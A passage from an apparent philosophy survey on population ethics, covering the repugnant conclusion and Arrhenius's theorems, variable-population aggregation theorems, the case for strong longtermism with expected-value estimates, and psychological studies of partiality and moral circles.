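| Egalitarian dominance | 101 billion at 3 | 303 billion |

No step makes things worse and the last makes them better, so by transitivity, a population of 101 billion people at level 3 is better than one of a billion at level 100. If lives at level 3 are barely worth living, this is the repugnant conclusion. Every step holds under the total rule. The first fails under the average rule, and also under the critical-level rule if *c* is above 3. The second fails under Sider's rule.

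Most people who want to avoid the conclusion also reject the first step. That step is hard to fault, because the original people gain and the newcomers have lives worth living. Still, Parfit told Arrhenius that he rejected mere addition (adding good lives without affecting anyone else) when the newcomers' lives would be barely worth living. Arrhenius's third theorem therefore doesn't assume dominance addition. It assumes instead that adding people with good lives is never worse than adding people with bad ones (a condition against sadism), and that a small loss to one person can't outweigh large gains to any number of others.

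To see how this works, suppose that many people will live at level 3 whatever we do, and that we can add a group of people at 100. The proof has four steps:

1. Lower one of the original people from 3 to −1 and raise the rest from 3 to 100. If there are enough of them, this is no worse.
2. Replace the person at −1 with a huge number of people at 1. By the condition against sadism, this is no worse either.
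3. Move everyone to level 2, by inequality aversion.
4. Raise everyone to level 3, by egalitarian dominance.

So it would have been better to add a huge number of people at 3 than the group at 100. This is nearly the same conclusion as before, but the proof no longer assumes that adding good lives is harmless. To block it, one would have to reject an assumption that seems more secure.

In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) addresses people willing to accept the repugnant conclusion. He replaces the condition that rules it out with one that rules out the worse "very repugnant conclusion", in which the larger population also contains people in terrible suffering. The total rule also implies this conclusion. A billion people at −100 together with 1.1 trillion at 0.2 have a total of 120 billion, which is more than the 100 billion total for a billion people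 at 100. Someone who thinks suffering matters more than happiness might accept the original conclusion but not this one. Thomas found a mistake in Arrhenius's proof, but the conditions do imply a slightly weaker version of the result, which Thomas considers not much less repugnant.

### Accepting the conclusion

Every theorem of this kind includes a condition against the repugnant conclusion or something close to it, so Greaves notes that anyone who accepts all of these conclusions avoids the theorems. Michael Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* argues that the intuition against the repugnant conclusion is among the best candidates for revision, because several factors may distort it and the theories that avoid the conclusion have even less intuitive implications. For example, we are bad at imagining large numbers and may underestimate the sum of many small amounts. We may also picture lives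 barely worth living as bad lives, or imagine ourselves in one of the populations and prefer the one where we would be better off.

Parfit (2016) replied that even if we can't picture a trillion people, we can understand the claim that no number of barely good lives would be better than many excellent ones. This answers the point about large numbers well, but it does less to show that we are judging the right kind of life. In *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, Tännsjö argues that the intuition counts against the total rule only if every instance of the conclusion seems repugnant, and that some instances don't. A critic could answer that one clear counterexample is enough to refute a general rule.

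Another response is to reject inequality aversion, on the ground that excellent lives contain something that no number of mediocre lives can match. A billion people falling from 101 to 2 might then be a loss that no number of gains from 1 to 2 could make up for. Thomas objects that an excellent life can be reduced to a mediocre one in a finite number of tiny steps, each worth about as much as a gram of chocolate. If no number of small gains lower down can outweigh the whole fall, then at some step one gram of chocolate must matter more than any number of larger gains to people who are worse off. That is hard to believe unless the scale of wellbeing has a gap in it.

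### Giving up completeness or transitivity

One could also say that some populations are incomparable. One version of this view replaces the single critical level with a range, and counts one population as at least as good as another only if it is at least as good at every level in the range. With a range from 0 to 1, a billion people at 100 and a trillion at 0.2 are incomparable, because the larger population is better if *c* is 0 and the smaller is better if *c* is 1. Adding 1,000 people at 0.5 is also incomparable with adding one at −100. This view avoids the worst implications of both rules, but it seems odd that it doesn't let us say that adding the thousand decent lives is better.

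Arrhenius's proof from 2000 assumes that all populations can be compared. He doubts that someone who ranks populations only by wellbeing could have a good reason to call an excellent population and a barely good one incomparable. His 2011 theorem drops the assumption. People who think some populations are incomparable can still resist the theorem, but they have to reject one of its conditions outright, since each condition requires one population to be better than another or at least as good.

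Larry Temkin and others have suggested that "better than" isn't transitive. Each step in the table could then be acceptable even though the last population is worse than the first. Arrhenius replies that we can restate his theorems in terms of what a person ought to choose, without assuming transitivity. The result is a situation in which every available option is wrong. This is also a problem for people who think morality is mainly about duties rather than ranking outcomes.

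### No longer treating it as a test

In 2021, 29 economists and philosophers, including Zuber and Venkatesh, proposed in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* that population ethics should stop making avoidance of the repugnant conclusion its central goal. They agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, and that the fact that many plausible principles imply it is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent. They also agreed that a theory's other properties matter and may be decisive. They did not endorse the conclusion or the total rule.

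Those who agree do so for different reasons. Some think the conclusion is true. Others think populations that large may never be possible, so theories that differ on the conclusion may lead to the same choice in every real decision. Others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning for the conclusion to be a useful test.

Some of them also argue that the average rule has repugnant implications once we count people our choices can't affect. Suppose that 100 billion people have already lived, at an average of −10. Adding a billion people at 100 would raise the average over all of history to about −8.9, but adding a trillion at 0.2 would raise it to about −0.7, so adding the trillion is better by the average rule. This example depends on a very gloomy view of the past, but the rule's defenders can't dismiss it as irrelevant, since they use imaginary cases to object to the total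 rule.

Online commenters complained that the statement *Avoiding the repugnant conclusion is not necessary for …* (2021) offered little argument and relied on its authors' prestige. Dean Spears, a coauthor, replied that it takes a substantive position. The number of signatures is weak evidence for its position. But if every available theory has some implausible implication, we can't reject a theory merely for having one. Parfit came to a similar view late in life, and called it a "mistake" to have dismissed strong arguments because their conclusions seemed implausible.

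### Harsanyi's theorem with a variable population

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem derives a weighted sum of utilities from rational choice under risk and the Pareto principle, but it assumes a fixed population. Several recent theorems extend his approach to cases where people may or may not exist. They mainly support adding up wellbeing, with or without a critical level, and count against rules like averaging it.

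*Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber, 2023) illustrates this with a choice between two prospects whose outcomes depend on a coin toss. A dash means that the person doesn't exist.

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| First prospect, heads | 1 | 1 |
| First prospect, tails | – | 7 |
| Second prospect, heads | 1 | 9 |
| Second prospect, tails | – | 1 |

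The choice makes no difference to Ann. Bob is certain to exist, and the second prospect is better for him because it gives him an even chance of 1 or 9 instead of 1 or 7. The second prospect therefore seems better overall. But the first is better according to the average rule, because its expected average is 4, compared with 3 for the second.

Gustafsson and colleagues turn this reasoning into a premise about people who are certain to exist, so it never requires comparing existence with non-existence. They also assume that one prospect is better than another if its outcome is at least as good however the coin lands, and better in at least one case. With some further conditions, these premises imply that we should maximise the expected sum of people's wellbeing, after adjusting each person's wellbeing by some increasing function and subtracting a critical level.

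Neither premise requires equal weight. A rule that counted Ann's wellbeing ten times as much as Bob's would satisfy both, so equality requires a separate condition such as anonymity. *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?* (Lederman, Tarsney and Spears 2024) states this condition explicitly and applies it even to populations of the same size that contain different people. Critics who reject that extension of anonymity in Clare's case can therefore resist the theorem at the same point. Because of the adjustment to wellbeing, a prioritarian can accept the result, and the equal-weight axiom doesn't follow from it.

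In *Foundations of utilitarianism under risk and variable population* (2022), Spears and Zuber build equality into another premise. They assume that if one possible person is more likely to exist than another, it is better to give the likelier person the higher of two levels of wellbeing. A rule that gave Ann ten times Bob's weight would violate this premise whenever Bob was slightly more likely to exist than Ann.

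Lederman and colleagues also give an argument against incomparability. Suppose that Ann, Bob and Cait would all have equally good lives if they existed. In one lottery, heads produces all three of them and tails produces only Ann. In another, heads produces Ann and Bob, and tails produces Ann and Cait. Ann is certain to exist in both, and Bob and Cait each have an even chance, so the lotteries seem equally good. If we make Ann slightly better off in the first lottery, it should become better than the second. They add the premise that one lottery can't be better than another unless at least one of its possible outcomes is at least as good as one of the other's. So either the outcome with three people or the outcome with one must be comparable to an outcome with two. Together with their other premises, this rules out a range of critical levels, leaving only one.

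The premises do not determine that level. If it is the level of a neutral life, the repugnant conclusion follows. If it is higher, the sadistic conclusion follows. If it is lower, creating some people whose lives are not worth living would count as an improvement.

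## Whether help should go mainly to the far future

The choice between population rules matters most when the numbers are very large. If humanity lasts another million years, which would not be unusual for a mammal species, and 10 billion people live in each century, then 100 trillion people are still to come, or about 12,000 for each person alive today. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should be a main concern in many choices made now. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the stronger view that these effects are the most important feature of what we do today.

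### What is best and what we ought to do

Greaves and MacAskill defend two theses about the most important decisions people now face. The first, about value, is that every option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The second is that we ought to choose such an option. The far future starts at some distant date, such as a century from now. Greaves and MacAskill judge options by the evidence available at the time, not by how things turn out.

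They mean decisions about how a society or philanthropist should spend money that could go to any cause, and about which career a person should choose. Wilkinson points out in *How to neglect the long term* that even their thesis about duty covers only the most important decisions. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, add that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view.

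| Premise | Kind |
|---|---|
| A benefit of a given size is equally valuable whoever receives it and whenever they live | Equal weight |
| The expected number of future people is vast | Empirical |
| We can predictably change the chances of outcomes that would last a very long time | Empirical |
| Adding people with good lives makes an outcome better, or we can improve the lives of people who will exist anyway | Population ethics, partly empirical |
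| We should compare risky options by their expected value | Choice under risk |
| When the stakes are high enough and the sacrifice is comparatively minor, we ought to choose an option close to the best | Duty |

Equal weight is only the first premise of the argument, so someone can accept it and still reject the conclusion. The argument doesn't strictly need equal weight either, since Greaves and MacAskill think a prioritarian could accept nearly the same argument. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, a shorter statement of the case by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, also separates the moral claim that it doesn't matter when consequences happen from the factual claim about how many people could exist.

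The premise about lasting outcomes is necessary because the predictable effects of most choices fade. Extinction is an exception, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a $100 gift raises the chance that 10¹⁴ future people will exist by one in a trillion. Since 10¹⁴ × 10⁻¹² = 100, the gift is worth 100 lives in expectation, although it will almost certainly make no difference. Greaves and MacAskill assume that malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 spent on nets saves 0.025 lives. The first gift therefore does 4,000 times as much expected good.

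The one-in-a-trillion figure matches their example of risks from artificial intelligence (AI). They assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe as bad as extinction in the next century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. The $1 billion then lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000, and $100 lowers it by one in a trillion. They make similar estimates for finding the remaining large asteroids and for strengthening health systems against pandemics. The table shows the expected number of lives per $100 for three estimates of the future population.

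| Example | 10¹⁴ people | 10¹⁸ people | 10²⁴ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

With 10¹⁴ future people, only the AI example does better than bed nets. It would do better with any future population above 25 billion, but it has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill admit there is no hard quantitative evidence for such estimates.

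Their main estimate of the expected future population is 10²⁴, which depends on small chances that people will settle space or that conscious digital minds will exist. Such chances strongly affect an average over many scenarios. A 50% chance of imminent extinction only halves the expected population, whereas a one in a billion chance of a solar system with 10²⁷ inhabitants is enough to produce the middle estimate of 10¹⁸.

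A later version of the paper is a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), an Oxford collection by supporters and critics. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, cites a prepublication version of the chapter for a very conservative estimate of 100 trillion people and a more reasonable one of at least a quadrillion. A quadrillion normally means 10¹⁵, which is a billion times lower than the main estimate from 2021. With 10¹⁵ people, the pandemic example would save about 0.2 lives per $100, still more than nets, but the asteroid example would save fewer than nets. It seems safest to rely on 10¹⁴, which appears in both the 2021 version and Curran's account of the later one.

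Even an estimate of 10¹⁴ future people may be too high. David Thorstad has argued that the expected value of reducing such risks is far lower than longtermists claim. If humanity faced a 10% risk of extinction every century, for example, it would last only about ten more centuries on average, and the expected number of future people would be about 10¹¹. One can reply that the risk might fall, and that a 1% chance of a safe future with 10¹⁴ people would by itself add 10¹² to the expected number. Wilkinson finds Richard Chappell's reply to Thorstad persuasive.

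Nets may also have lasting effects, which the comparison leaves out. Alexandrie and Eden (2025) argue in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that in standard population models, reducing the risk of extinction is not uniquely cost-effective. Greaves and MacAskill allow that nets might turn out to be the best way to help the far future, though they doubt it. If nets were the best way, strong longtermism would still be true, but it would imply that we should buy nets.

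### Views on which adding people has no value

The arithmetic counts the non-existence of 100 people as a loss of 100 lives. That follows from the total rule if future lives will be good on average. It follows from a critical-level rule only if those lives will be above the critical level on average, and from the average rule only if future people will be better off than people have been so far.

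On a person-affecting view, the absence of future generations is not worse for anyone. Extinction would still kill everyone alive, about 8 billion people. If $100 cuts the risk of extinction by one in a trillion, it saves an expected 0.008 lives. Spending the same $100 on bed nets would save three times as many.

However, some choices may affect how well future people live without much affecting how many there are. Greaves and MacAskill imagine an authoritarian leader who uses advanced AI to take over the world and make an ideology permanent. The future population might be huge either way, but people could have much worse lives under that regime. Suppose that 10¹⁴ people will exist whatever we do, and that a gift has a one in a trillion chance of raising them all from level 40 to level 60. The gift has the same expected value as raising 100 people by 20 units each for certain. This calculation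 doesn't require counting anyone's existence as a benefit.

The people in the two futures would still be different individuals, so we have to be willing to compare them. Someone who thinks Clare should wait and have Nora instead of Max already makes this kind of comparison. The theory that Thomas sketched, which matches equal numbers of different people, also allows it. But a view that rules out comparing different people gives us no reason to prefer the better future.

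*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests that making good futures better may be a higher priority than avoiding catastrophe. This view could appeal to people who are neutral about adding lives. It could also appeal to pessimists who think a long future would be bad on balance, since they could still want it to be less bad.

### Tiny probabilities

If you must choose between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion, the gamble saves a million people in expectation, a thousand times as many. But if you take it, the thousand will die and you will almost certainly save no one. Many people think it is at least permissible to save the thousand. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

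They reply with an argument from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. The argument starts with the certain rescue of a thousand people, then repeatedly reduces the probability of success by 1% of its current value while making the number of people rescued much larger. Each new gamble seems better than the one before. But after about 2,750 steps the probability is down to one in a trillion, and if "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than the certain rescue. To avoid this conclusion, we would have to say that at some step no increase in the number rescued, however large, could make up for a slightly lower chance of success.

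Greaves and MacAskill also argue that the probabilities may not be so tiny. We wear helmets and seat belts to avoid risks of one in a million. By their figures, a government that spends $1 billion on AI safety would have a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, while an individual who gives $10,000 would have only a one in ten billion chance. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, similarly suggest that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

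But it would be odd to ignore the individual's chance completely. If 100,000 donors each give $10,000, together they give $1 billion. If each followed a rule of ignoring chances below one in a billion, the rule would stop them from doing what a single government with the same money should do. This counts against a simple cut-off, though it doesn't show that expected value is always the right guide.

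### Ignorance of long-run effects

A trip to the shops can affect when a couple conceive, and so who lives in a thousand years. We have no idea whether such effects will be good or bad, so Greaves and MacAskill think they cancel out in expectation. They think AI safety research is different because it has an intended effect, and that it would be too pessimistic to consider the research no more likely to succeed than to backfire. Even if backfiring were almost as likely, and the net benefit were only a hundredth of their estimate, $100 would still save one life in expectation, assuming 10¹⁴ future people. But if we can't tell whether the research is more likely to succeed or backfire, assuming a larger population doesn't strengthen the argument for funding it.

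History gives some reason for doubt. A longtermist in the Middle Ages might have tried to spread Christianity by force, without thinking of the benefits of science. Greaves and MacAskill answer that we are probably missing something equally important, but still have to act on the best estimates we can make now. Those who know too little can pay for research or invest the money for later. In 1790 Benjamin Franklin set aside £1,000 each for Boston and Philadelphia, and by 1990 the two funds had grown to almost $5 million and $2.3 million. But invested money can't prevent a catastrophe that happens before anyone spends it.

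Another worry is that the probabilities are arbitrary. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is only 0.001% and $1 billion would prevent only 0.001% of such catastrophes. With 10¹⁴ future people, $100 would then save 0.001 lives, far fewer than the same money spent on nets. Greaves and MacAskill call this combination unreasonable, but accept that this is contentious.

Some philosophers think that when evidence is this poor, we should use a range of probabilities and call one option better only if it has the higher expected value throughout the range. If the research does more harm than good on some of those probabilities, it is not better than nets. But nets aren't clearly better either, because we know just as little about the distant effects of the lives they save.

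People also tend to prefer gambles with known odds, which would favour bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill consider this preference irrational. They add that an altruist who shares it should care about uncertainty in how the world will go, not in how much difference they make. Nobody knows how likely extinction is, and preparing for pandemics does not make that more uncertain.

### Small chances against urgent claims

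Suppose Arthur, a philanthropist, can pay for a treatment that is almost certain to save ten patients who will otherwise die. He could instead fund AI security research that would halve a one in a million risk of a catastrophe killing all 100 million people in a country. The research would save 50 people in expectation, but Curran argues that Arthur must pay for the treatment.

Unlike Taurek, Curran grants for the sake of argument that saving more people in expectation does more good, but objects to adding up many weak claims to outweigh a strong one. Each patient would almost certainly survive if helped, while each of the 100 million would gain only a one in two million chance of survival.

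Some opponents of full aggregation let lesser claims add up if they are serious enough. On their view, saving ten people from quadriplegia can outweigh saving one from death, but preventing headaches cannot, however many there are. Curran tests whether a claim is serious enough by asking whether you could permissibly refuse to bear the smaller loss yourself to spare someone else the greater one. If a child is choking across the road, you must cross to save them, even at a tiny risk that a car will hit you. So, by this test, a tiny risk of death does not count against someone else's nearly certain death.

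One might answer that we should consider how many people will die, whoever they turn out to be. If the 100 million faced independent risks, Arthur could be confident that the research would save about 50 of them. But they face a single catastrophe, in which either everyone dies or nobody does, and the research is 99.99995% certain to make no difference. So Arthur can't tell the patients that 50 other people will die if he treats them.

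Nets are less certain to help any particular person than Arthur's treatment is. On GiveWell's figures, one net has about a 1 in 690 chance of preventing a death. That is about 145 times the 1 in 100,000 reduction in risk that $1 billion of AI spending would give each future person, and a large net programme is very likely to save somebody. The online essay *If Contractualism, Then AMF* (the Against Malaria Foundation) argues that contractualists should generally favour very poor people alive now over future people, even when helping future people has more expected value.

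The objection may also rule out worthwhile protection against unlikely disasters. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, her chapter in the Oxford collection, Curran considers a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing a city of 10 million. Making the city safe would save 5,000 people in expectation, but by the same reasoning the government should treat one dying patient instead. Curran replies that a government can justify a whole programme of disaster protection, because some disasters will happen and the programme will almost certainly save lives. She admits that this reply doesn't justify a programme with only a 70% chance of saving anyone, unless some aggregation is allowed, and that it could justify a useless project if the project were added to a useful programme.

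Greaves and MacAskill give other examples, such as a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War. One soldier makes very little difference to anyone else's chances, but may still have a duty to fight. They concede that none of their examples involves leaving identified people to die. Heikkinen (*Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, 2022) thinks longtermists should argue against these views rather than try to accommodate them. This seems right, because Curran's argument applies to most efforts to prevent rare catastrophes, including catastrophes that threaten only people alive today. Curran suggests that there may be no moral theory that both protects urgent claims and permits such efforts.

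### Permission to favour people alive now

Greaves and MacAskill move from what would be best to what people ought to do by arguing that the permission to favour oneself and one's family matters less as the stakes rise. In wartime, for example, people may have to give up luxuries or live apart from their families. The argument does not require anyone to torture people for the sake of the future, and it is compatible with the view that parents might always be permitted to save their own child.

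A personal prerogative hardly applies to the choice between charities, because someone who has already decided how much to give loses little by switching. The prerogative matters more in deciding how much to give. When saving a life cost $4,100, a multiplier of about 2,000 was needed to let someone earning $70,000 a year keep everything. At $1 per expected life, as in the AI example, the multiplier would have to be about 8 million.

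Favouring nearer generations is a different kind of permission. If we give each future person 1/500 of the weight of someone alive now, the lowest weight Mogensen suggested, $100 in the AI example still saves the equivalent of 0.2 lives, eight times as many as it would if spent on nets. A pure time preference of 1% a year reduces this to about 0.004, fewer than nets would save, so the argument depends on rejecting constant discounting.

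In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen also rejects the principle that high stakes make permissions and constraints insignificant. He argues that the non-identity problem may stop us from inferring that we ought to do what is best, since the people who live in a worse future would not have existed in a better one. Greaves and MacAskill reply that governments clearly ought to act on climate change, even though climate policy also changes who will be born. That is a good reason to think we have some duty to improve the lives of future people, but it doesn't show that this duty outweighs our duties to people alive now.

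Floris (2026) defends a position between these two. He argues that people in the distant future already have rights, but less stringent ones than present people have. He thinks this is incompatible with strong longtermism but consistent with a moderate version.

Even strong longtermism does not imply that most help should always go to the far future. Greaves and MacAskill compare the value of additional spending at a time when very little money goes to the far future. They report that in 2020 the only major foundation focusing on AI risks spent less than $30 million a year on them. They are not sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects.

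## What people believe and do

Philosophers on every side of these debates appeal to what most people think, for example about parents who neglect their children or couples who decide not to have any. Psychologists and economists have tested some of these claims. Most of their studies ask people to judge imaginary conduct or divide imaginary money, so they measure opinions rather than behavior. A few involve small sums of real money, and two include people who donated an organ to a stranger.

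### Dividing money in sixty countries

*Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2025) reports a survey of 63,788 people in 60 countries. Interviewers asked them to imagine dividing $1,000, or a comparable sum in local currency, between two people with the same standard of living. One was a random stranger from the respondent's country. The other was a relative, a friend, a neighbour, or someone who shared the respondent's religion or ethnic background. In the final question, the two people were a compatriot and a person from anywhere in the world.

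On average, respondents gave about 63% of the money to the person closer to them. In 55 of the 60 countries, they favoured relatives most. When they divided money between a compatriot and someone from anywhere in the world, they gave the compatriot about 62%. But they split the money equally in half of all their answers, and gave everything to the closer person in only 15%. The average share for the more distant person ranged from about 26% in China, India and Israel to 46% in Ethiopia. People in richer countries were, if anything, slightly less impartial.

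Half of the respondents were asked what they thought was morally right. This wording lowered the closer person's share by only 0.6 percentage points, so most people who favour those close to them seem to think they are right to do so.

We can try to estimate from these answers how much extra weight people give those close to them. If the benefit of money rises with the logarithm of the amount received, someone who gives 63% to the closer person counts that person's gains about 1.7 times as much as a stranger's. This is far below the multiplier of about 2,000 that would justify what well-off parents spend on their children. But the estimate ignores what the recipients already have. If each has $20,000 a year, the first dollar and the thousandth do them almost the same amount of good, so anyone with a multiplier of 1.7 should give the closer person everything. A split of 63 to 37 looks more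 like a compromise between loyalty and fairness. We also can't tell from the question what people would do if the stranger were much poorer, as strangers who receive aid usually are.

People's answers are somewhat related to how they behave. People who split the money equally were about 6 percentage points more likely to have helped a stranger in the past month than people who gave it all to the closer person. In an earlier American study, answers to similar questions correlated strongly with choices about real money. More impartial people also gave less to local organisations and more to national or international ones.

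### Judging people who help their relatives

When Singer's mother developed Alzheimer's disease, he spent more on her care than his own arguments allowed, and said that "it is different when it's your mother". In *What We Owe to Family*, McManus and colleagues (2020) ask how people would have judged him if he had gone on helping strangers instead. They ran five experiments with American adults, using stories about much smaller favours.

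In one story, John helps a woman move her furniture into a flat down the hall. She is either a stranger or a cousin he has not seen or spoken to in years. In a second version, both women are moving in and John helps only one of them. In a third, one woman is moving in and John stays at home playing video games. The table shows which John the participants judged morally better, and by how many standard deviations.

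| What the person did | Study 1 (209 people) | Study 2 (193) | Study 3 (304) | Study 4 (305) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped the only one in need | Helped stranger, 0.17 | Helped stranger, 0.25 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Helped one of two | Helped relative, 0.38 | Helped relative, 0.35 | Helped relative, 0.46 | Helped relative, 0.35 |
| Helped nobody | – | – | Neglected stranger, 0.16 | Neglected stranger, 0.34 |

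When nobody else needed help, people gave slightly more credit for helping a stranger than for helping a relative, though this difference was clear only in two of the four studies and in McManus and colleagues' pooled results. When the helper had to choose between the two, people favoured helping the relative in all four studies. Both patterns make sense if people think we owe help to relatives but not to strangers, because helping a stranger is then a favour, while passing over a relative breaks an obligation. When McManus and colleagues asked about obligations directly, the answers fitted this explanation.

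The obligation to help relatives first seems fairly light, at least for help with furniture. In the first study, people who helped a stranger instead of a relative still scored 4.91 out of 7, which is better than neutral. In the third, participants judged them a standard deviation better than people who ignored a relative and helped nobody. Surprisingly, even a long-lost cousin counted, though she and John have no intimacy or shared activity. Perhaps people think ancestry matters in itself, or they apply a general rule about families without asking whether it serves its purpose in this case.

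Participants' partiality depended on the setting. In the fifth experiment, with 388 people, some of the stories involved roles that call for impartiality, such as a professor who has time to advise only one of two students. Participants thought more highly of the professor when she chose a student she didn't know than when she chose her cousin's daughter. This result fits both Davis's account of limited scope and the simpler view that fairness outweighs duties to family.

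In these stories, the relative and the stranger need about the same help, but *Biased benevolence* (2021) reports four studies in which the more distant people stood to gain more. Participants still found helping them less acceptable when it meant not helping someone closer with the same resources. The result held when everyone was at the same physical distance, which supports Singer's suspicion that resistance to helping distant strangers has more to do with relationships than with how far away they are.

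### Living with an impartial person

Being impartial may put a person at a social disadvantage. In all four studies in *The costs of being consequentialist*, participants expected an impartial person to be less loyal and to make a worse friend or spouse, even when they didn't rate that person as less moral. *The Effect of Impartial Beneficence on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* reports three experiments in which 1,378 participants cooperated less with an impartial person than with a partial one. This seems to be because they saw impartial people as less warm, though not as less competent.

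Those participants had no relationship with the people they were judging. Amormino, Kagel and colleagues (2024), in *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality*, studied 59 people who had given a kidney to a stranger, 71 who hadn't, and the closest friend, partner or relative of each. Participants made choices such as whether to give $145 to the person closest to them or split $150 equally between that person and someone they knew less well. The equal split gives the closest person $70 less and the other person $75 more. The researchers paid out a tenth of one randomly chosen decision, so choosing the equal split might cost a participant's husband or best friend about $7.

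Kidney donors were more willing to split the money equally, but their partners were about as happy with the relationship as other people's partners. On a satisfaction scale from −4 to 4, donors' partners scored 0.29 points lower after adjusting for age, income and gender (95% confidence interval from 0.65 lower to 0.07 higher). The data were about four times as likely if the groups did not differ as if they did. A second questionnaire, on topics such as companionship and reliability, gave weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

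This is reassuring about donors' current relationships. However, participants chose whom to nominate, and that person had to agree to take part, so the study would have missed any friends and spouses who had already left. Donors' partners were also more generous than other people's partners, so how well an impartial person's relationships go may depend on whether the other person shares their values.

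### Whether wide concern leaves less for those nearby

"Impartial beneficence" is psychologists' term for the view that we must give distant strangers as much moral weight as our closest relatives (*Beyond Sacrificial Harm*). In *Impartial Beneficence Predicts Greater and More Uniform Concern for Others*, Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2025) asked 1,716 Americans how much care people owe each other in various relationships, and how much blame or guilt is appropriate for failing to provide it. People who more strongly endorsed impartial beneficence expected more care for socially distant people, but no less for socially close ones.

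*Impartial Beneficence Trade-Offs* (Ragelis, 2026) reports two British studies in which people who endorsed the principle of impartiality were more willing to help a stranger instead of a friend if the stranger's need was greater. Someone can care about a friend as much as anyone else does and still help that friend less often, because more people have a claim on their help.

Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, compared 119 effective altruists and 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger with 176 ordinary adults. Effective altruists belong to a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the time and money it gives. Both the effective altruists and the organ donors expressed more concern than ordinary adults for every category of people outside their own circle, including villains. The effective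 altruists expressed less concern for friends and family than the other two groups, while the organ donors did not differ from ordinary adults. So people can make a large sacrifice for a stranger without caring less about their families. The effective altruists' principles might have reduced their concern for friends and family, or the movement might attract people who already felt this way.

People also do not always act on the principles they endorse. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues gave participants 16 choices between a more and a less effective cause, and one of these choices determined where a real dollar went. Among both effective altruists and organ donors, those who endorsed impartial beneficence more strongly were no more likely to pick the more effective cause. Effective altruists who endorsed it more strongly did not report giving or volunteering more either. Effective altruists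 as a group score high on the principle, so the differences between them may be too small to predict much. But Amormino and colleagues found something similar among kidney donors, whose division of money between other people depended on how generous they were with their own money, not on how strongly they agreed with impartial beneficence.

### Liberals, conservatives and the heatmap

In political arguments, such as the American dispute over *ordo amoris*, people often assume that those who care about foreigners must care less about their own families. Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, ran seven studies of how political views relate to moral concern. In one, with 3,364 people, conservatives reported slightly more love for their families and liberals slightly more love for their friends. Both correlations were only 0.065, so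 politics accounted for less than half a percent of the variation. Politics was more strongly related to wider loyalties. Among 14,178 people, conservatism correlated at 0.28 with identifying with one's country and at −0.34 with identifying with all humanity.

In a smaller study, 131 people divided a fixed number of "moral units" among 16 categories, from their immediate family to all things in existence. They also clicked on the ring of a diagram that best represented the extent of their moral circle, and liberals tended to click further out. The clicks recorded how far people's concern extended, not where it was strongest. *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* (Dolan, 2026) describes how a heatmap of them became a meme, which right-wing commentators and the US Department of Homeland Security misread as showing that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their own friends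 and families.

Law, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion*, tested the claim with a nationally representative sample of 1,000 Americans, 3,201 people from earlier online studies and 899 new participants. When participants could rate each category as highly as they liked, those who cared more about distant groups did not care less about people close to them. People across the political range put family and friends first. Dolan reports that the most conservative people in the national sample were the one exception. They showed no clear gap between their concern for insiders and for outsiders because they expressed less concern for their relatives, but this result did not recur among the 899 new participants.

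Trade-offs appeared only when the 899 participants had to divide 100 points among different recipients. Liberals then gave more than conservatives to plants and future generations and slightly less to family and friends, though every political group still gave family and friends the most. Differences in political views often explained only 1% to 3% of the variation in concern for distant groups. We can therefore infer little from someone's politics about how they rank their family, though the points were imaginary and participants gave up no real resources.

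### Future people and the size of populations

The 100-point task shows that Americans give future generations some weight. Unlike the survey of economists on discounting, it doesn't show how that weight changes with time. There is more evidence about which populations people consider better. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. Some of the experiments test intuitions that philosophers have treated as common ground.

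One experiment tested whether people see an asymmetry between creating miserable people and creating happy ones. In it, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither good nor bad, then rated how adding one person would change it, from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08, so participants thought the first was about as good as the second was bad. Even adding a neutral person scored slightly above the midpoint, at 4.23.

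An earlier study by Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues summarise, asked about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% of participants thought the child's possible happiness and possible suffering were both morally relevant, while 15% thought only the possible suffering was. These results count against Narveson's claim that "we" are neutral about making happy people. They are compatible with Broome's suggestion that the couple would do nothing wrong by not having the child, since a consideration can be relevant without creating a duty.

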